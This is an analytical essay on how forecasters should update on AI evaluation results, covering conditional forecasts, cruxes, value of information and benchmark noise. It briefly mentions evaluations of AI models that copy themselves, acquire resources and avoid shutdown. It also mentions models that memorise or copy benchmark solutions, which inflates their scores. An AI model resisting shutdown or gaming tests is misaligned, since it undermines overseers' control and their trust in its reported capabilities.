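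Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested Cunningham's claim and reached the opposite conclusion. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 professionals from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average and used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, like LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants gave each scenario a probability and forecast growth, employment and inequality, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn. The second set of forecasts makes it possible to separate disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about its effects.

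The forecasts have to fit together arithmetically. If p is the probability of rapid progress, then:

overall forecast = p × forecast if progress is rapid + (1 − p) × forecast if it is not

For some questions, participants also gave 10th and 90th percentile estimates of the outcome, both overall and under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and used the curves to infer forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' sets of answers had no coherent solution, because the overall range was too narrow for the probability they gave to rapid progress.

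The economists did disagree about the pace of AI progress. On average they gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%, but a quarter put rapid progress at 6.7% or less and another quarter at 20% or more. Even so, the variance decomposition attributed most of the disagreement about long-run economic outcomes to disagreement about the effects of highly capable AI, and a smaller part to disagreement about the pace of progress.

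A rough calculation with the published medians suggests why the pace matters so little. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance, and expected annual growth in the late 2040s of 2.5% overall and 3.5% if progress is rapid. By the formula, that implies growth of about 2.4% if progress is not rapid. Increasing the probability of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20%, with everything else the same, raises the overall forecast only from 2.46% to 2.61%. There is far more room for disagreement about what happens under rapid progress. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for that scenario, they found a 10% chance that growth would exceed 8.4%, and about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. Some of this spread reflects each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between economists.

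Strong evidence of rapid progress could therefore make economic forecasts diverge. The median forecasts of economists and AI professionals for growth in the late 2040s are 2.5% and 3.0%. If both groups became certain of the rapid scenario and kept their conditional forecasts, the medians would be 3.5% and 5.3%. The gap would more than triple, from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, even though the groups would agree completely about capability.

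Two features of the design may exaggerate the role of economics. The scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030, so economists who picture the same rapid scenario can still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2045, and that would count as a disagreement about effects. The economists also cited ageing, trade wars and immigration in explaining their growth forecasts, and differences over these would remain even if AI stopped improving. The finding concerns outcomes such as growth and employment, so it doesn't show that people who disagree about when AI will automate research do so for economic reasons, and Patel and Erdil mostly don't. But it is a good reason not to move directly from a surprising benchmark result to a new GDP forecast.

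### One result and several likelihood ratios

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, and a more sceptical forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance. A model then scores far above the previous record on a research benchmark. How the gap between their forecasts changes depends on each forecaster's likelihood ratio.

| How they read the score | Optimist's likelihood ratio | Sceptic's likelihood ratio | Optimist's new probability | Sceptic's new probability | New gap |
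|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the same strong evidence | 2.67 | 2.67 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| The optimist expected the score anyway | 1.2 | 6 | 64% | 60% | 4 points |
| The sceptic thinks the test is a poor guide | 4 | 1.1 | 86% | 22% | 64 points |

In the first row, both forecasters thought the score had an 80% chance of appearing if the claim was true and a 30% chance if it was false. Each raised their probability for the claim by 20 points, so the gap between them stayed the same. In the second row, the optimist thought such a score was likely whether or not the claim was true, while the sceptic gave it a 60% chance if the claim was true and only 10% if it was false. The score surprised the sceptic far more, and the two almost agreed afterwards.

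The third row resembles the dispute over what benchmarks mean. The optimist thinks the score had an 80% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. The sceptic puts these chances at 88% and 80%, believing that companies will train their models to do well on the test whether or not they are close to automating research. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same score, and the gap between their probabilities grows by 24 percentage points. Their probabilities could even move in opposite directions. If the sceptic thought that companies work to raise benchmark scores mainly when real research progress is disappointing, the sceptic's likelihood ratio could be 0.8, and the probability would fall from 20% to about 17%.

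An observer who can't decide which forecaster reads the test correctly should average the probabilities they give the score, not their likelihood ratios. In the third row, an observer who gives each reading an even chance, whether or not the claim is true, should put the chance of the score at 84% if the claim is true (the average of 80% and 88%) and 50% if it is false (the average of 20% and 80%). The likelihood ratio is then 84/50, or about 1.7, which moves an observer who starts at 40% to 53%. Averaging the two likelihood ratios would give 2.55 and move the same observer to 63%. The sceptic's reading lowers the answer this much because it makes the score likely even when the claim is false.

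### When more evidence doesn't produce agreement

Such gaps close once enough results come in if the forecasters know how often high scores appear when the claim is true and when it is false. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply the odds by 59,049, which takes a forecaster from 5% to above 99.9%. A forecaster who starts at 50% ends up with almost the same probability.

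Acemoglu, the economist with the low productivity forecast, proved with Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz that this can fail when people are unsure what the evidence means. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), they consider two people who watch the same endless series of high or low results. High results appear at one fixed rate if a claim is true and at another if it is false, but neither person knows these rates. If each person spreads their probability continuously over all rates between 0 and 1, both for a true claim and for a false one, neither ever becomes certain whether the claim is true. If they have the same beliefs about the rates but different priors about the claim, they will also never agree.

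The reason is that the series eventually reveals the share of high results, and after that it has nothing more to teach. In the limit:

posterior odds = prior odds × (how probable that share was if the claim is true ÷ how probable it was if the claim is false)

Suppose 80% of the results are high, and both forecasters think an 80% share is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A forecaster who started at 50% moves to 75%, and one who started at 5% moves to 14%. Another million results with the same share would not change either estimate. If the forecasters also disagree about what an 80% share implies about the claim, they can end up further apart than they started.

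The disagreement can persist largely because both people assume that every rate is possible. If they agreed that a share above 70% could never occur unless the claim were true, enough results would settle the argument. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz also show that a little doubt about the rates can be enough to sustain disagreement. When people are nearly sure of the rates, whether they end up close to agreement depends on how much probability they give to rates far from the ones they expect.

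Companies and testers keep changing the models and the tests, so AI benchmarks don't form an endless series with fixed rates. The theorem still applies when two forecasters watch score after score beat expectations and continue to disagree about whether that happens only when AI is close to automating research. More scores of the same kind can show precisely how often models beat expectations, but they won't resolve this disagreement. The forecasters need evidence whose meaning they agree on, such as whether AI can complete a month-long research project that neither of them thinks a company could train for specifically.

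## Writing down updates before the result arrives

Writing down an update in advance makes it harder for a forecaster to fit the reasoning to the score. If two forecasters both do this, they can also see whether they interpret the test the same way.

Forecasters write down updates in advance as conditional forecasts, which are the probabilities they would give the target question if a given result occurred. They call a question that resolves sooner a crux if its answer would change someone's view of the target question. Questions about evaluation results make convenient cruxes because they resolve within months or a few years, while the target question may stay open for decades.

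### Four numbers that have to fit together

The crux needs a definition precise enough that people who disagree about AI will still agree on whether the event happened. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The models have to show these abilities in real-world conditions or a close simulation, and if evaluators disagree, a panel decides. A less successful question was whether at least four peer-reviewed examples would show AI models pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals", which are goals, such as gaining resources, that help with almost any larger goal. One participant called their own forecast on this question essentially meaningless because everything depended on who was judging.

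The forecaster then gives four numbers: the chance c that the event occurs, the current probability p for the target question, the probability p₁ if the event occurs, and the probability p₀ if it doesn't. They have to satisfy:

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

A forecaster who expects to be more worried on average after seeing the result has reason to be more worried already. Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a high score. They say a high score would raise their estimate to 40% and a low score would leave it unchanged. Their expected estimate after the result is then 28%, which is inconsistent with their current 25%. If the 25% and both figures for the high score are right, a low score should lower their estimate to about 21%.

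Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples in which the possible updates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the starting forecast. A worried forecaster puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. The forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, and 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. A sceptic starts at 1% and names a different event, also with a 20% chance, that would raise the forecast to 3.37%. Without that event, the forecast would fall to 0.41%, and the weighted average is again 1%.

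The likelihood ratio follows from the same numbers:

likelihood ratio if the event occurs = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

The worried forecaster's ratio is about 0.2. By Bayes' rule, this forecaster must think the event has a 5% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 25% chance if it isn't. The sceptic's ratio is about 3.5, from chances of 67% and 20%. Showing forecasters these implied chances is worthwhile because if the sceptic finds 67% far too high, one of the original four numbers needs to change.

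In the study, participants gave c, p and p₁, and the researchers calculated p₀ from the equation. This makes almost every set of answers look consistent, because p₀ is calculated to fit the other three numbers even when one of them is a mistake. Asking participants for all four numbers takes longer but catches more mistakes.

The equation also limits how much a result can raise a forecaster's probability. Since p₀ can't be negative, p₁ can't exceed p/c. If a forecaster gives the target question 20% and is 90% sure of a high score, a high score can raise that 20% to at most 22%. A surprisingly low score could reduce it to zero. For a sceptic at 0.1%, no event with more than a 10% chance of happening can raise the probability above 1%.

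A conditional forecast also covers everything the event would reveal about the world, which may differ from what the event would cause. For example, strict AI regulation might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but a forecaster could reasonably become more worried on hearing that it had passed, because governments may have acted in response to something alarming. Forecasters therefore need to know which they are estimating, and for updates on evaluation results, it is what the result would reveal.

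### How much a result is worth

Value of information (VOI) measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from a crux. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate it as:

VOI = c × K(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × K(p₀, p)

K(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A forecaster's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and K is the average improvement in that score from saying a instead of b when a is correct. K is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

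The worried forecaster could learn at most 0.81 bits about the target question, by finding out the answer itself. The crux provides 0.042 bits, or about 5% of that. The sceptic is already nearly certain and could learn at most 0.081 bits, so the 0.0077 bits the crux provides are over 9% of the sceptic's maximum.

VOI is one of several measures in use. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) describe three families of measures, based on likelihood ratios, expected reduction in uncertainty, and absolute change in probability. They warn that these families can rank the same questions differently. VOI as defined above belongs to the second family because it equals the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The two examples show how much the choice of measure matters.

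| Measure | Worried forecaster (25%) | Sceptic (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if the event occurs | 0.20, a factor of 5 | 3.5 |
| Average change in probability | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |
| VOI | 0.042 bits | 0.0077 bits |
| Share of maximum VOI | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The worried forecaster's crux is stronger on the first three measures and weaker on the last. Someone whose decision depends on the probability may care most about the change in percentage points. The share of the maximum is fairer for comparing how well a question suits forecasters whose initial probabilities are far apart.

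Likelihood ratios also do not reflect how likely the event is. In the study, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. That is a likelihood ratio of about 13, but the sceptic gave the disasters only a 0.25% chance by 2030, so the question had almost no value of information. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. They are worth writing down because they would require a large update, even though waiting for them is unlikely to be informative.

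### How much a result would narrow a disagreement

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much closer a crux should bring two people. It starts from a measure of their disagreement, D, which adds K in both directions. For a yes-or-no question, this simplifies to the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

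VOD = D now − [g × D if the event occurs + (1 − g) × D if it doesn't]

The two people may disagree about how likely the event is, so g is a compromise between their probabilities. Its odds are the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product of the two odds). A positive VOD means they should end up closer together, and a negative VOD means they should end up further apart.

In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' illustrations, Alice gives AI doom a 60% chance and Bob gives it 1%. Both would say 60% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, but Alice is 99% sure that it will and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. If it arrives, they will agree. If it doesn't, Bob falls to 0.4% and they disagree slightly more than before. The compromise chance of AGI arriving is 50%, and VOD is about 40% of their original disagreement. AGI's arrival is an unusually good crux because Alice and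 Bob agree on the chance of doom if it happens but disagree about whether it will.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues developed these measures for an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given AI-caused extinction by 2100 less than a 1% chance. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

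The target question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants from both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls in which opponents summarised each other's views. They and the researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

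The two sides barely converged, with the concerned group's median falling from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rising from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments may explain little of even this change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. Most of the researchers from other fields surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* also didn't report a simple change of mind after working with an opponent. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not and 41% gave more complicated answers.

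METR's test for dangerous capabilities was the best crux for bringing the two sides together. Counting both its quick and slow versions, it was the most effective question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The median concerned participant gave a positive finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. If METR found nothing by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's probability of catastrophe would fall to about 23%, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

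Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle of the ranking for this question, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the finding is positive | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it is not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

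The compromise chance of a positive finding is 22.17%. In the published result, the crux should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. The researchers calculated that percentage using the logarithmic measure D, then applied it to the gap in points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so the expected narrowing is about 1 point rather than 1.2. On either calculation, one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks should remove about a twentieth of the disagreement.

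Even that small narrowing depends on whose probability the observer uses. The expected gap is still 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. By the equation for conditional forecasts, Yael can't expect her own probability to fall on average, and she expects Blake's to barely move. Blake thinks that METR will probably find nothing and that Yael will then become less worried. Two people can expect a result to narrow their gap in percentage points on average only if at least one of them expects the other's probability to move toward their own.

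The researchers measured this by recalculating the sceptics' VOI using the probabilities the concerned group assigned to each event. For the METR question, the concerned group expected the sceptics to learn more than a hundred times as much as the sceptics themselves expected. Such a difference suggests that the two sides should bet on the result. It also identifies a disagreement that the evaluation can at least partly settle.

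Many popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their view at all if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required testing of AI systems before release. Each group's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. Most sceptics would ignore this, so the question was also the one most likely to widen the gap between the groups. In the median pair for that question, the expected gap grew from 30 points to about 33.

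With 11 people in each group, many of the finer rankings are unreliable. When the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the original ones, the sceptics' top question beat any given rival only about three-quarters of the time, and the order of their weaker questions was mostly chance. The low value of each question is less likely to be due to chance, but the study measured only one question at a time, and several surprising results together might move people much further than any one of them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to handle such combinations by asking experts to arrange informative questions into simplified Bayesian networks, which represent how the answer to one question changes the chances of another.

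The 2030 deadline also limited how much the questions could settle. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. A test in the 2020s could do little to settle a disagreement about the centuries in between. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute adds that people would probably disagree less already if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement.

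### METR's forecasts of faster AI research

An evaluation result is more likely to change a forecast if the forecast question is close to what the evaluation measures. In the 2025 survey on a threefold acceleration in AI progress, METR and the institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether "effective compute" would grow by as large a proportion in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, it increases fourfold if a model is trained with twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much to do the same job.

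The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. On the supposition that AI would beat human researchers at month-long projects by 2027, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR concluded that observing whether AI can beat researchers at such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. However, nearly all the change came from the superforecasters, and these figures cover only the case in which AI succeeds.

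Suppose, for illustration, that both groups give success a 20% chance and that we treat each median as one person's forecast. If AI fails, the superforecasters should then fall to 5.5% and the experts to 19.9%. The gap would shrink from 12 points to 2.5 after a success and grow to about 14 after a failure, so the expected gap is still 12. The month-long projects are a good test of the disagreement because success would nearly end it, but nobody should count on the result to bring the groups together.

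Forecasters expected to learn little from an RE-Bench score of 1.4, roughly the average of the best human scores across the tasks. One of them thought such a score very likely because superhuman coding was already the baseline scenario. By the limit described earlier, someone nearly sure of a high score can't raise their forecast much when it arrives.

High expectations can't explain every small update. Another participant put the chance of the score at 50% or more, and at exactly 50%, the score could in principle double the forecaster's probability of acceleration. This participant was cautious because RE-Bench has few tasks and they don't change, so companies will end up training for the test to some degree, even unintentionally. A third doubted that the benchmark captures novelty and open-ended planning, which may matter a great deal for speeding up AI research. Both objections are about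 what the score means, and they would still apply if the score came as a surprise.

An observer should distinguish between two reasons forecasters might ignore a high score. If they all expect it, a low score should make them update strongly, but if they think the test is a poor guide, they should update little on a low score too. Asking only about a high score can't separate these cases, which is another reason to ask for forecasts under both outcomes.

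Experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but not about its consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas superforecasters were split on this and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. The medians could easily change in a larger survey, because there were so few participants and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

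### When the condition comes true early

Some of the events forecasters considered have now happened. The 2023 adversarial collaboration asked whether, by 2030, AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved Hilbert problem or the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, more than three years before the deadline.

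The participants' own conditional forecasts imply that they should hardly react. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved it and 0.10% if it didn't. These were ten-minute forecasts, and the participants may not have allowed for how AI would find the solution or what else it would be able to do by then. The forecasts were also about catastrophe, so they don't conflict with the large change in Patel's view of when AI will match human researchers.

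In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in which forecasters said how their forecasts would change if AI met certain conditions. AI met one of those conditions years earlier than they had expected. Their conditional forecasts show only how they expected to update, so researchers have to ask the same people again to learn whether they did.

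People can also depart from a written update for good reasons. Suppose a forecaster says that their probability of some event would be 30% if AI passed a certain test by 2030. That figure is an average over the dates on which AI might pass. The forecaster may put the probability at 50% if AI passes by the end of 2026 and 25% if it passes later, and think that a pass by 2030 has a one-in-five chance of coming by the end of 2026. The average is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25%, or 30%. If AI passes in 2026, the forecaster should move to 50%, but an observer who had recorded only the 30% would mistake this for an overreaction.

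A written forecast should have separate entries for an early result and for one that meets the definition only on a technicality. Rosenberg and colleagues note that when asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture it fighting off a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture an innocuous case that barely qualifies. If both write down what they would conclude from a weak, a typical and a dramatic version of the event, they are less likely to argue afterwards about which one they meant.

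### Testing cruxes against prediction markets

While conditional forecasts record how people think they would react, CruxBench measures how beliefs actually move, using prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events. Dai and colleagues chose 293 questions on which the market had already paid out, excluding sport, cryptocurrency and weather. For each question, eight AI models each received up to ten news articles and wrote one crux that they predicted would be answered within a given 30-day period. Another AI model then determined whether and when each crux had been answered.

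The score is K, in bits, for the change from the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer to its average in the 24 hours after. Calculating it doesn't require an estimate of the crux's probability. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so the score for a single crux is not its VOI. But the average score over many cruxes estimates the average VOI of a model's questions, if the market is well calibrated and the answers caused the price changes.

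Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. A randomly chosen moment in the same period scored 0.007, because prices move anyway. For a market at 50%, 0.016 bits corresponds to a move to about 57%, and 0.007 to about 55%. The other five models did not clearly beat random timing. The best moment in hindsight averaged 0.129 bits, or a move from 50% to about 71%, but no forecaster could have reliably found it in advance, because some of the largest price moves came from noise or unforeseen events.

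The lead over random timing is narrow, but the questions contained useful information. When three other AI models learned the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average squared error of their forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Models' CruxBench scores also had a correlation of 0.90 with their place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Stronger models have come out since, and they should write better cruxes if that pattern holds.

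Small differences in wording had large effects on questions' scores. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. When police arrested two people on 25 October, the market moved sharply and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had adjusted, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

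AI evaluations involve the same choice. A company often announces its own score first, and an independent tester publishes another later, as happened with o3 on FrontierMath. A crux based on the independent score uses better evidence, but forecasters may have done most of their updating before that score arrives. An observer can write down two updates, one for the company's announcement and another for how far the independent score confirms it.

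## Judging how precise an evaluation result is

Forecasters may disagree about a benchmark result because the test is noisy or because they hold rival theories of AI progress, and the spread of their forecasts can look the same in either case. Estimating the noise directly helps an observer tell these cases apart. Noise is anything that changes a score without a matching change in the capability the observer wants to measure. Some of it depends on the number of tasks, and the rest on how people built and ran the test.

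### Sampling error

A benchmark contains a small selection of the tasks its makers could have chosen, and a different selection would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. If the tasks are unrelated and each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

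About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would average over the whole pool of tasks. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. A score of 50% on 50 tasks has a margin of about 14 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 7 points below the median forecast in the AI Digest survey. With 500 tasks in the benchmark, that gap is about four standard errors, so chance in which tasks were included is unlikely to explain it. On a 50-task test, the same gap would be well within the margin of error.

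The formula underestimates the standard error when tasks are related. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores to allow for this. On DROP, a reading test, the error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from just 12 software projects, so its standard error may also be larger than the formula gives.

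Language models can also give different answers to the same question. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems in each of two runs, but it solved only four of them both times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation "prediction noise" and the error from the choice of questions "data noise". Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of solving each task is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A second run cuts the variance by a third and six runs cut it by five-ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

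Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions, so comparing them task by task cancels part of the data noise. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 84% on the same 500 tasks. If the scores are treated as independent, the four-point lead has a margin of error of 4.8 points, so it could easily be luck. If the models' results on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 3.4 points and the lead looks real. This calculation requires the models' results on each task, which companies often leave out of their announcements.

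### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Adding tasks doesn't help if many are faulty. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real software problem and the surrounding code, then runs hidden tests on the model's solution. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers filter out bad tasks from an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other companies to do the same.

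OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions because the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task could be passed only by creating a function named "get_annotation", which a model would have had to guess.

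If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The median forecast of 88% in the AI Digest survey would then have been impossible to reach, and the actual score of 80.9% would have been close to the maximum. Much of the shortfall may therefore have come from errors in the test rather than slow progress in AI. Epoch AI's reviewer had doubted this explanation, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and different models had together solved 87% of the tasks.

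Models may have solved some of the faulty tasks because the answers were in their training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included information about a later version of the software. When OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material, all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, sometimes word for word.

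Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. Removing the faulty tasks leaves 369 passes out of 418, which raises the score from 80% to 88%. The model may have memorised answers to some of the sound tasks, so 88% could be too high. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, but did not say how many points this added.

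OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision classified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while a separate group of engineers classified 34.1% as broken. Even on the lower figure, a model that failed every broken task could score at most 72.6%, so more than 7 points of the record score must have come from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lax that incomplete solutions could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

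Another auditor, in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", but the estimate also shows that observers can't be sure how much to correct a score for faulty tasks.

### Graders, effort and selective reporting

Many benchmarks use an AI model to grade answers, and a different grader may give a different score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness contributed 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses contributed another 17%. In Messing's safety and political ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small, so the true ones were roughly two to three times as large.

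With enough tasks, the choice of grader can become the main source of error:

total standard error = √(sampling variance + grader variance ÷ number of graders)

A score might have a sampling error of 1.8 points from 500 tasks and a standard deviation of 3 points between graders. With one grader, the total error would be 3.5 points. Using 2,000 tasks instead would reduce it only to 3.1 points, while using three graders on the original 500 would reduce it to 2.5. Tests with an answer key don't have this grader error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Messing found that most of the error came from the choice of questions, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% when the instructions were reworded.

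Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into getting the best from a model. In an early example, OpenAI's score for o3 on FrontierMath was 25%, while Epoch's was 18.7%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or small pieces of text, when it measures the length of hacking tasks they can complete. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the institute said that without this limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare, but it also means the score underestimates what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

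AISI allowed far more effort in a later test, in which models had to break into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI noted that a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. But the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones. More runs would not remove either bias, or show how the models would do on a different network.

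Companies also choose which scores to publish. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will on average score about 3 points above the model's true level, so publishing only that score will mislead readers even if it is reported accurately. An observer can't correct for this without knowing how many versions the company tried.

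Even published scores can change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication. OpenAI then considered restoring the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning setting that customers could not buy. An observer should record the settings and date along with the score.

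### Scores near the ceiling

The same announcement gave GPT-6 Astra's score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest section, as 97.6%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. The simple formula gives a 95% range of 93% to 102%, but a score can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works better near 0% and 100%, gives about 87% to 99.6%.

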